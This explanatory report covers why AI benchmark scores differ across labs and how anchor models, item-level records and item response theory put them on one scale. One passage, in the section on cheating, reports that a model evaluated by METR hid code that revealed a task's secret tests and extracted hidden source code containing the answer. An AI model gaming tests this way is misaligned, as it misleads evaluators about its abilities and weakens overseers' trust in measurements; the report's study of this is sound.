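# Comparing AI evaluation results across labs: anchor models, item-level records and the limits on releasing them

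## What makes two AI evaluation results comparable?

AI evaluation means testing AI models to find out what they can do and how they behave. Testers usually evaluate language models with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, and usually report the result as a single number. Developers publish these numbers for their own models, and government institutes and independent testers publish others. Two results are comparable if a reader can learn something about the models from the gap between them. Often a reader can't, because the testers ran their tests differently.

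LLaMA 65B, a language model that Meta released in 2023, has two well-known scores on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The model scored 63.7% with one harness and 48.8% with another on the same questions. A harness is the software that presents items to a model, collects its responses and scores them.

Meta's LLaMA 65B scored far lower on MMLU in the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face, than the 63.4% reported in *LLaMA* (2023). Hugging Face ran the model through three evaluation harnesses and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The code from the Berkeley team that created MMLU gave 63.6%, and HELM, a harness from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), gave 63.7%. The leaderboard's own choice, a harness from the non-profit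 lab EleutherAI, gave 48.8%.

The prompts differed a little. EleutherAI's version left out the opening line that names the subject and put the word "Choices" before the options. The scoring rules differed much more. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The Berkeley code compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the most probable letter as the model's answer. HELM required the model to produce the right letter as text, so a model whose most probable next token was some unrelated word got no point. EleutherAI's harness calculated the probability of each complete answer (the letter followed by the full wording of the option), so a model could lose the point because the wording of the correct option was long or improbable. Hugging Face did not measure how much of the gap came from the prompts and how much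 from the scoring.

No fixed correction would have reconciled the numbers. LLaMA 65B scored 14.9 percentage points lower on EleutherAI's harness than on HELM, while RedPajama 7B, a much smaller model, scored 6.5 points higher. The ranking changed too: Falcon-40B trailed LLaMA 65B under the first two harnesses but beat it, 52.7% to 48.8%, under the third. EleutherAI's contributors soon rewrote their MMLU code to match the original, which closed this gap. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a common format and public repository for evaluation results, still keeps both scores as valid records, with accompanying details that explain the difference. That seems right, since each score is correct under its own procedure.

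### From one item to a total score

One of the MMLU items that Hugging Face reproduced is about how the 2008 financial crisis affected America's international reputation. An item is one question or task in a benchmark, and this one consists of the question, four options and the correct answer, A. The harness turns the item into a prompt. For MMLU, it normally puts five solved questions before the new one to show the model the expected form of answer. The harness then sends the prompt to a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version of a model, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. The scoring rule converts the model's response into an item score, here 1 or 0. The total score is the share of items scored 1.

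Other tests have more steps. A second language model, called the judge, often grades answers to open-ended questions against written criteria. A model that acts as an agent needs a scaffold, which is the tools, prompts and control loop that let it take one action after another. Testers may also give a model several attempts at each item, and the score then depends on how they combine the attempts. A model that solves an item once in four tries earns 0.25 if the tester averages the attempts, 1 if a single success is enough, and 0 if most attempts must succeed.

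An item-level record contains the input, settings, response and score of one model's attempt at one item. The scores from many records form a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. A model's overall score is the average of its row, but the average does not show how the model scored on each item. Two models that each score 50% may have solved the same half of the items or opposite halves.

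### Rerunning, reanalysing and comparing

An outsider who wants to check a published score by rerunning the test needs the same model snapshot, items, harness and settings. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore tells third-party evaluators to record the model version, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompt templates and the inference settings. It also asks them to name the provider that served the model, because the same model can have materially different capabilities when served by different providers.

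Published results seldom include all the details needed to rerun an evaluation. In the repository of Batzner and colleagues, which held more than 200,000 results in May 2026, the platform that served the model is missing or unknown for 98% of them. That figure mostly reflects results taken from academic papers. If each of the collection's 31 reporting formats counts equally, the platform appears in 27% of entries on average and the temperature in 23%, so most results still couldn't be rerun.

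Even complete information about how an evaluation was run does not guarantee an identical result. Outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks from HELM and compared their item scores with the official ones. On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the scores agreed. On another benchmark they could not compare any scores, because the order of rows in the source data had changed and the same recipe now produced a different set of items.

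Unlike rerunning an evaluation, reanalysing its original item-level records requires no access to the model, so it remains possible after a developer has withdrawn the snapshot. It is also cheap, whereas Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing every run in their collection would cost roughly $221,000 with a mid-priced model, on assumptions they describe as conservative. An outsider can use the records to recalculate the total, apply another scoring rule or look for broken items. In the HELM reruns, the official records for one model, Pythia, were found to contain empty responses on a reasoning benchmark. These had been scored as zero, and the total alone would have suggested that the model was unable to do the tasks.

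A reanalysis is limited by what the tester saved. If the records for LLaMA 65B had included the probability of every possible next token after the prompt, one run would have been enough to apply both the Berkeley and HELM scoring rules. A file that only marked each answer right or wrong would not have been enough to apply either. Even complete records can't show that the model would respond the same way today.

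Item-level records are scarce despite their usefulness. Every benchmark run generates them, but testers routinely discard them after calculating the totals, according to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper that argues for making their release the norm. The same researchers have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. The number of models covered varies by dataset, from 11 to 252.

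Third, an outsider may want to compare one lab's result with another's. This requires a shared reference, an idea with a long history in the science of measurement. In the international vocabulary maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), the entry *metrological comparability of measurement results* defines results for quantities of the same kind as comparable when they trace back to the same reference. For example, the distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London are comparable because both trace back to the metre. The companion entry, *metrological traceability*, requires a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations between the result and the reference.

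AI evaluation has no standard unit of measurement, so testers can only compare results through what their tests have in common. The simplest way is to run the same items under the same procedure. How much of the procedure must match depends on the purpose of the comparison. The International Network holds that scoring criteria and graders should always be the same across the models being compared. Prompts and settings don't always have to match. A tester who wants to know the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to each model, since a prompt that works badly with one of them reveals little about its abilities.

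Developers have often compared models under looser conditions. *LLaMA* compares an instruction-tuned version of the 65B model, which scored 68.9% on MMLU, with competing models, using scores taken from those models' own papers. The episode with the three harnesses gives readers reason to doubt small differences in such a table.

Results can be perfectly comparable from one lab to the next and still not measure the skill being tested. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes an imaginary coding benchmark with items from a popular tutorial site. The rankings barely change between runs, and the top models are exactly those that had the site in their training data. This is contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Scores on such a benchmark would measure memory instead of skill.

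### Anchor models and anchor items

When two labs use different benchmarks, a model that both have tested can serve as the reference. Such a model is an anchor model. Suppose Lab A runs benchmark X and Lab B runs benchmark Y, with these invented results:

| Model | Benchmark X (Lab A) | Benchmark Y (Lab B) |
|---|---|---|
| P | 70% | no score |
| Q | no score | 55% |
| R (anchor model) | 60% | 40% |

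R, in the bottom row, scored 60% at Lab A and only 40% at Lab B, so Lab B's test was harder, at least for R. P scored 15 points higher than Q, but on the easier test. P beat R by 10 points at Lab A, while Q beat R by 15 at Lab B, which favours Q if anything. The size of Q's lead depends on how much difference in ability a point represents on each benchmark. Linking addresses this by using shared models or items to place results from different tests on one scale, usually with a statistical model of ability and difficulty.

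A single anchor model is weak evidence for comparing two labs' results. R's 20-point drop reflects both the difficulty of the items and everything else Lab B did differently, and those other differences need not affect P and Q in the same way. In the 2023 figures, EleutherAI's harness would appear to make MMLU about 15 points harder than HELM does if LLaMA 65B were the only anchor, but 6.5 points easier if RedPajama 7B were.

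Results can also be linked through anchor items, which stay unchanged across versions of a test. In a response matrix, these are shared columns, while anchor models are shared rows. Suppose the owner of a 500-item benchmark replaces 450 items and keeps 50. Last year's models took the old version, this year's take the new one, and no model has taken both. If this year's models do better on the 50 old items, they are probably stronger, and their results on the other 450 then indicate how hard the new items are.

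Outsiders need only total scores to make a rough comparison through an anchor model, as in the table above. To use anchor items, they need item-level scores or at least a separate subtotal, because a total over 500 items does not show how a model did on the 50 anchor items. Anchor items can leak into training data, and a provider can alter or withdraw an anchor model.

Without row R or any shared items, the gap between 70% and 55% doesn't show which model is better. P may be better, the two may be equally good with X the easier benchmark, or Q may be better if X is much easier. Each explanation fits the data exactly because a score depends on the model's ability relative to the difficulty of the items. If we assume that Q is more able and benchmark Y is correspondingly harder, Q's expected score is still 55%. Testing on thousands more items would make both percentages more precise but wouldn't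 resolve the ambiguity. That requires some other common reference, such as a large pool from which both labs drew their items at random.

### Who holds the evidence

Developers who test their own models, which is called first-party evaluation, have the most information about the results. They have every snapshot, including the ones they never release, along with the settings, the responses and knowledge of the training data. However, they publish mainly overall scores. *LLaMA* was fairly detailed by this standard, reporting average MMLU scores for four groups of subjects and, in an appendix, for each of the 57 subjects.

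Some third-party evaluators, or independent testing bodies, belong to governments. The International Network brings together the European Union and institutes from nine countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya. Government institutes hold the logs of their own tests, and sometimes items that nobody else has seen, but they tend to publish their findings as summaries. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set up a programme in 2026 that withholds its test data from models before testing, beginning with models that process images as well as text. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on draft guidance, NIST wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations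 "are only beginning to emerge".

Independent testers, such as universities, non-profits and companies, usually reach closed models through the same paid interfaces as any customer, which limits what they can rerun. For example, the Berkeley scoring rule for MMLU needs token probabilities, which, as Hugging Face pointed out, the providers of closed models do not always expose. Testers control their own records, and some release them. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) tested the major models with the same prompts, except for Claude, published every raw prompt and prediction, and compared its scores with the developers' own. Other testers publish less about each item. The company Artificial Analysis, for example, combines benchmark scores into indices and adds each model's price and speed.

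Benchmark owners hold the items and the answers. Some publish both, while others limit contamination by keeping a held-out set, which they withhold from the public and, as far as possible, from developers. Other labs cannot rerun a test with private items without the owner's help. The owners of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repair tasks, maintain a public repository of the submissions behind their ranking, while the ARC Prize leaderboard gives a score and a cost per task. ARC Prize also tests models itself.

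## Why do evaluators get different scores for the same model?

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it claimed a score of 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that built the benchmark with OpenAI's funding, ran its own test of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%, as Gülen reported in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”* (2025).

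OpenAI's claim may well have been accurate. Its December results also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to a news report carried by Business Ghana, and the higher score seems to have come from a version of o3 that used more computing power than the public one. Epoch had no part in OpenAI's tests, so its methodology page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, can list only possible reasons for the gap: a better scaffold, more computation, or a different set of problems (180 against Epoch's 290).

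Researchers have since measured many of the possible causes separately. These causes arise at every stage of a run, from choosing the items to deciding how to handle a model that cheats.

### Different items under the same name

A benchmark can keep its name while its contents change. FrontierMath had 350 problems in 2025, and a later update by Epoch AI reduced it to 338. Evaluators also leave items out. Epoch AI noted in a review of benchmarking pitfalls that infrastructure trouble limited OpenAI to 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solves 70% of those 477 would score 66.8% if the missing 23 counted as failures.

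Items can even change by accident, as they did when Batzner and colleagues reproduced HELM results. The researchers ran three small open models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on fourteen benchmarks, which gave 42 pairs of official and local results. They matched the records by a hash, a code computed from the text of the prompt and its correct answer, so that only identical items could match. This worked for 39 pairs but failed for the three from Entity-Matching, a benchmark built from pairs of product listings. The official and local runs of that benchmark each had 1,000 items with the same identification numbers, but none of the items were the same.

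HELM draws these items at random from a table, using a fixed seed (a number that makes a random draw repeatable), so the selection depends on the order of the rows. A newer version of pandas, a data-processing library, had changed that order. Batzner and colleagues confirmed this by running the recipe in both software environments. The older one reproduced the official items, and the newer one reproduced the local items. Anyone who had matched the records by number would have unknowingly compared answers to different questions.

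### Prompts and random sampling

GPQA-Diamond is a simple benchmark of 198 difficult science questions with four options each, but Epoch AI found that four well-known code packages for running it word the prompt differently and set default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried various prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs of one implementation varied about as much, so the prompts may have made little difference. If we treat each question as an independent trial, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1−p)/198), or about 3 percentage points at 77%.

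For a selection of top models, Epoch AI found no statistically significant difference between the GPQA scores that developers reported and its own. GPQA has too few questions for this comparison to detect a gap of a few points, but it would have detected one as large as the o3 discrepancy.

When the temperature is above zero, a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second attempt. This probably explains why the official and local WikiFact scores disagreed in some comparisons in the HELM reproduction, since the recipe sets the temperature to 1. The scores agreed for 92.2% of the comparisons with Pythia, 92.0% with Vicuna and 92.7% with Falcon.

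Batzner and colleagues show why agreement between runs can stay below 100%. Suppose a model gets an item right with probability p. Two independent runs both succeed with probability p² and both fail with probability (1−p)², so they agree with probability p² + (1−p)². That is 50% for an item the model gets right half the time, 92% for one it gets right 4% of the time, and 100% for one it always or never gets right. Averaged over all items, agreement equals p̄² + (1−p̄)² + 2Var(p), where p̄ is the average probability of success and Var(p) is the variance of p across items. For the same p̄, a mixture of very easy and very hard items therefore produces more agreement than a set of equally difficult ones.

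The WikiFact recipe specified five answers per item. The local records stored all five, but the official records stored only one, so the comparison was slightly uneven. Batzner and colleagues still consider the results consistent with ordinary random sampling.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

The same prompt can produce different responses even at temperature zero, where a model always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, reports that sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

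The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

A language model performs a huge number of such additions for each token. A server handles requests from many users in batches. The batch size affects how the server divides the sums among processor cores, and so the order in which it adds the numbers. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is.

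Variation in token probabilities between runs usually has no visible effect, because the most probable token is far ahead of the rest. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64% in another. Once the runs pick different words, everything that follows can differ too. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation directly and reports that it is negligible for token probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

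Yuan and colleagues also measured the effect on scores. They ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One was a small reasoning model, which writes out long chains of steps before answering. On AIME'24, which has only 30 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the twelve set-ups, compared with 1.04 points on MATH500, which has 500 problems. The two models without this kind of reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24. These runs used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With the more precise 32-bit format, the reasoning model's standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

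Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to the timing of parallel operations on the processor. Thinking Machines argues that this timing plays no part in normal text generation, and points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives the same result every time. Its researchers rewrote the relevant operations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 responses about Feynman were then identical. This is strong evidence that changes in batch size were the cause, at least on a single server with fixed hardware. With the fix, a test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. Only the server's operator can apply this fix or switch to 32-bit calculations.

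### Serving software and hosting companies

The largest disagreement among matched items in the HELM reproduction, for Pythia on SyntheticReasoning-Natural (a test of reasoning from stated facts and rules), had a simpler cause. In the official run, every response began with a line break, and the recipe cut each response off at the first line break, leaving nothing to score. The local responses weren't empty, and some earned points. The recipe set the temperature to zero, so random sampling did not cause the difference.

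The official run went through the hosting company Together AI, whereas the local run used a Hugging Face software library. The records in the shared format showed the empty responses, but Batzner and colleagues had to go back to HELM's original files and code to identify the host. They could not fully explain some smaller disagreements, mostly with Pythia. Possible causes include different number formats and slightly different copies of the model.

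Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through different hosting companies and found that each model's score varied by host. Some hosts returned errors when they received too many requests, and Epoch counted these as wrong answers in this experiment. Others cut responses short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. When requests went to Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason wasn't passed on, so the model performed the same at all three levels. These problems affected newer models more than established ones, which is a problem for evaluators who want to publish soon after a release.

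The way an evaluator connects to a model can change its score even when the host is working correctly. The developer Minimax reports a 23-point gap between its own interface and the standard one that many evaluators use on tau-bench, which tests how agents deal with simulated customers.

Readers of published scores can rarely check for any of this, since 98% of the results in the repository of Batzner and colleagues do not name the host. The limit on response length, which would help readers spot truncated answers, is given in an average of 23% of entries, with each reporting format weighted equally. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an account of the same project, reports gaps of up to 20 points between nominally identical evaluations.

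### Scaffolds and budgets

An agent's score depends heavily on its scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Which scaffold gives the higher score can depend on the model. On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent benchmark whose results Batzner and colleagues collected, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the Claude Code scaffold and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% with Claude Code and 51.1% with CORE-Agent. Two evaluators who each used a different one of these scaffolds would therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

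ARC-AGI-3 provides an even larger gap. Its items are unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules the model must work out for itself, and scores depend on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two conditions, which it calls harnesses, although they differ in what this report's terms would class as the scaffold. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

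| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 points at low effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

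OpenAI had already objected to the official harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out the game again at each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use these settings because its products do.

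ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as a way to compare developers' models through the same minimal interface. That is a reasonable aim, and so is testing what a model can do with the features designed for it, but mixing the two kinds of results is misleading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, press reports, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement over Sol. ARC Prize now intends to publish results from both harnesses with clear labels.

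The number of tokens a model can use also affects its score. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised its token limit per FrontierMath problem tenfold because models were increasingly running out. It reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models under the new limit.

### Grading

Evaluators can also compute different scores from exactly the same output, as with the MMLU scores of LLaMA 65B. Perplexity is a clean example because the difference is purely arithmetical. It measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. To calculate it, evaluators add up the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actual text, divide the sum by the length of the text, and take the exponential of the result:

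Perplexity = exp(total loss / N)

Perplexity can be calculated per token, word or byte. Batzner and colleagues compared a script that counts tokens with EleutherAI's harness, which counts words, on the WikiText text collection. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word, and OPT-6.7B had 10.86 and 12.29. Both methods gave the same total loss. A reader who knows how many tokens and words the text contains can convert one figure into the other, since perplexity per word is perplexity per token raised to the power of tokens per word. For Llama-2-7B, the two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word.

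Other grading differences are harder to undo. When a second model grades the answers or plays a customer, the choice of that model can affect the score considerably, according to Epoch AI. Graders can also contain errors. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been wrong on one of the hardest FrontierMath problems, which GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had in fact solved. That private set has 48 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points. Epoch could correct the scores by regrading the saved solutions.

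### Cheating, refusals and failed requests

Some runs have outcomes that are not clearly right or wrong. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, had this problem when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but the interval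 widened to 13 to 11,400 hours because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR does not regard any of the three estimates as a robust measurement. The treatment of cheating alone changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. How often a model cheats may also depend on the wording of the prompt and the task, so two evaluators with the same policy on cheating could still get different results.

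Scores also depend on how evaluators count refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 items correctly and refuses 20, it scores 60% when refusals count as failures and 75% when the evaluator drops them. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the evaluator might also accept an answer from a fallback model.

Evaluators must also decide whether to count failed requests as wrong answers or leave them out, even when the failures don't reflect the model's ability. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on the main FrontierMath set, requests for 10 of the 290 problems still failed after at least ten retries. Epoch marked those problems as incorrect and reported a score of 38%; leaving them out would have given about 39%. The errors were more serious for Grok 4 on the hardest problems, where they affected 8 of 48 problems and the model's score of 2% corresponds to one correct answer.

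### What better documentation can fix

Readers can remove some of these differences without a new run if the evaluator publishes enough detail. If two labs list their exact items, a reader with item-level scores can compare the models on the items both labs used. A reader who knows the formula behind a perplexity score can convert it. If the records flag cheating, refusals and failed requests, the reader can recalculate the score under a different rule for handling them.

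Documentation of prompts, scaffolds and budgets explains why two scores may differ, but not what a model would have scored under a different setup. If one lab used Claude Code and another used CORE-Agent, a reader cannot tell how the first lab's model would have done with CORE-Agent. The results for the two versions of Claude Opus rule out a standard adjustment for converting scores between scaffolds. Someone has to run the model again, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn it.

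Scores vary randomly even when every setting is recorded. Evaluators can estimate this variation by repeating the test, and Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the average over several runs with error bars, especially for small benchmarks. Repeated runs on one server can miss differences between servers. An outsider who tests a closed model through a commercial interface usually cannot see the batch size, number format or hardware, and so cannot document them.

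## How do shared anchor models put results on one scale?

An anchor model can show that one benchmark is harder than another. To compare other models across the two benchmarks, a reader also needs to know how much ability a lead of so many percentage points represents. Take these invented results, with 200 items in each benchmark:

| Model | Benchmark X (Lab A) | Benchmark Y (Lab B) |
|---|---|---|
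| M | 80% | no score |
| N | no score | 60% |
| R (anchor model) | 50% | 30% |

M and N may differ in ability even though both beat R by 30 points, because a percentage point does not represent the same gain in ability at every score. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* that a rise from 98% to 100% does not reflect the same gain as a rise from 50% to 52%.

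Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and items' difficulty on one scale, offers a better unit. Its simplest member is the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

logit(p) = ability − difficulty

Here p is the probability that a model gets an item right, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)). In the Rasch model, this probability depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the item's difficulty, as Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) explains for language models. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is one logit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two logits above.

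If all the items in a benchmark are equally difficult, a model's expected score is p. Two models that take the same benchmark face the same difficulty, which cancels when we subtract one model's logit from the other's. On benchmark X, M's 80% is 1.39 logits and R's 50% is 0, so M is 1.39 logits above R. On benchmark Y, N's 60% is 0.41 and R's 30% is −0.85, so N is 1.25 above R. M therefore leads N by only 0.13 logits.

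That lead is too small to show which model is better. The standard error of a score's logit is roughly 1/√(np(1−p)), where n is the number of items and p is the proportion answered correctly. For 200 items, this gives 0.18 for M, 0.14 for N, and 0.14 and 0.15 for R's two scores. If the errors are independent, the standard error of M's lead is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 0.31. A 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to 0.74 logits, so either model could be better. With these percentages, each benchmark would need about 4,100 items for the interval to exclude zero.

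### From items to whole benchmarks

The items in a real benchmark differ in difficulty, so total scores rise more slowly with ability. Suppose half the items have a difficulty of −2 logits and half +2. A model with an ability of 0 scores 50%, and a model with an ability of 1 scores 61%. On a benchmark where every item had a difficulty of 0, the second model would score 73%. Converting the totals to logits would put its lead at 0.45 on the first benchmark and 1 on the second.

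Epoch AI allows for this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1+e^(−x)), turns a logit back into a proportion. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly the expected score changes around that point. If every benchmark had a slope of 1, the formula would have the same form as the Rasch model, applied to whole benchmarks instead of items.

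Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a puzzle benchmark from the same series as ARC-AGI-3. Both have a difficulty of 145.4:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

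A ten-point lead on WeirdML therefore means a much larger difference in capability than a ten-point lead on ARC-AGI. A difference in slope could also reverse the order of M and N. If benchmark Y's slope were 0.8 and benchmark X's were 1, N's lead over R would be 1.25/0.8, or about 1.6, which is more than M's 1.39. N ranks above M whenever Y's slope is less than about 0.90 times X's.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced them. The scores came from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and covered about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if a chain of shared models and benchmarks connects them, although every link adds some error. Epoch AI now estimates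 a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It publishes the average capability as the model's ECI, with a 90% interval.

The researchers chose total scores because item-level data are unavailable for many benchmarks. This let them include more benchmarks, but it made their result depend on how questions are grouped into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves, its questions would get about twice the weight in the fit, without any new data.

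### Why the scale can be shifted and stretched

The ECI formula does not determine a unique set of numbers. If we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, all the differences between them stay the same, and so do all the expected scores. We can also divide every capability and difficulty by 10 and multiply every slope by 10. The two changes cancel:

10 × slope × (capability/10 − difficulty/10) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

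For a model with an ECI of 150, the formula gives 0.08 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.368 on WeirdML, and the sigmoid of 0.368 gives an expected score of 59%. On a scale one-tenth the size, 0.8 × (15 − 14.54) is also 0.368, so the expected score is the same. Because both scales make identical predictions, no amount of data can support one over the other. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability.

Whoever fits the formula has to settle the matter by choosing a zero point and a unit. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-5 had a capability of about 2.6, a figure that they admit means little by itself. For the published index, Epoch AI first fits the formula with difficulties that add up to zero and slopes whose product is 1. It then shifts and stretches the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and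 GPT-5 gets 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (model's capability − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's) / (GPT-5's − Claude 3.5 Sonnet's)

Epoch AI chose 130 and 150 for convenience, according to its *FAQ*. Scores are meaningful only for comparing models, and a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

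### Joining two separate datasets

Now suppose two labs have each fitted the formula to their own results. Each lab's scale has its own arbitrary zero point and unit, so a reader who wants to put Lab B's capabilities on Lab A's scale must find two numbers, a stretch s and a shift t:

capability on A's scale = s × capability on B's scale + t

One shared model isn't enough to determine both s and t. If it has a capability of 1 on A's scale and 10 on B's, then s could be 0.5 with t at −4, or s could be 1 with t at −9. A model at 12 on B's scale would be at 2 on A's scale in the first case and at 3 in the second. Adding a second shared model, at 3 on A's scale and 14 on B's, determines both values. The two shared models are 2 units apart on A's scale and 4 apart on B's, so s is 0.5, t is −4, and the model at 12 on B's scale is at 2 on A's.

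The two shared models need to differ in ability. Two equally capable models would give the same equation twice, so the stretch could not be calculated. With two nearly equal models, a small error in a lab's estimate would change the stretch a lot. Suppose the second shared model were at 1.2 on A's scale and 10.4 on B's, and Lab A overestimated it by 0.1. The calculated stretch would be 0.75 instead of 0.5. The original pair are much further apart, so the same error would change the stretch only from 0.5 to 0.525.

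One shared benchmark can replace two shared models, because it has both a slope and a difficulty. If a benchmark has a slope of 1 and a difficulty of 2 on A's scale, and a slope of 0.5 and a difficulty of 12 on B's, the stretch is 0.5/1 = 0.5 and the shift is 2 − 0.5 × 12 = −4, as before. To estimate the slope, each lab must have tested models of varied ability on the benchmark. Both labs must also run it under the same conditions, because a different harness can change a benchmark's difficulty. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% on MMLU with one harness and 48.8% on the same questions with another.

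One anchor model was enough to compare M and N because the Rasch model assumes every slope is 1, so only the shift had to be estimated. If the slopes can differ, the labs can't tell from the results for M, N and R whether M or N is better, no matter how many items they use.

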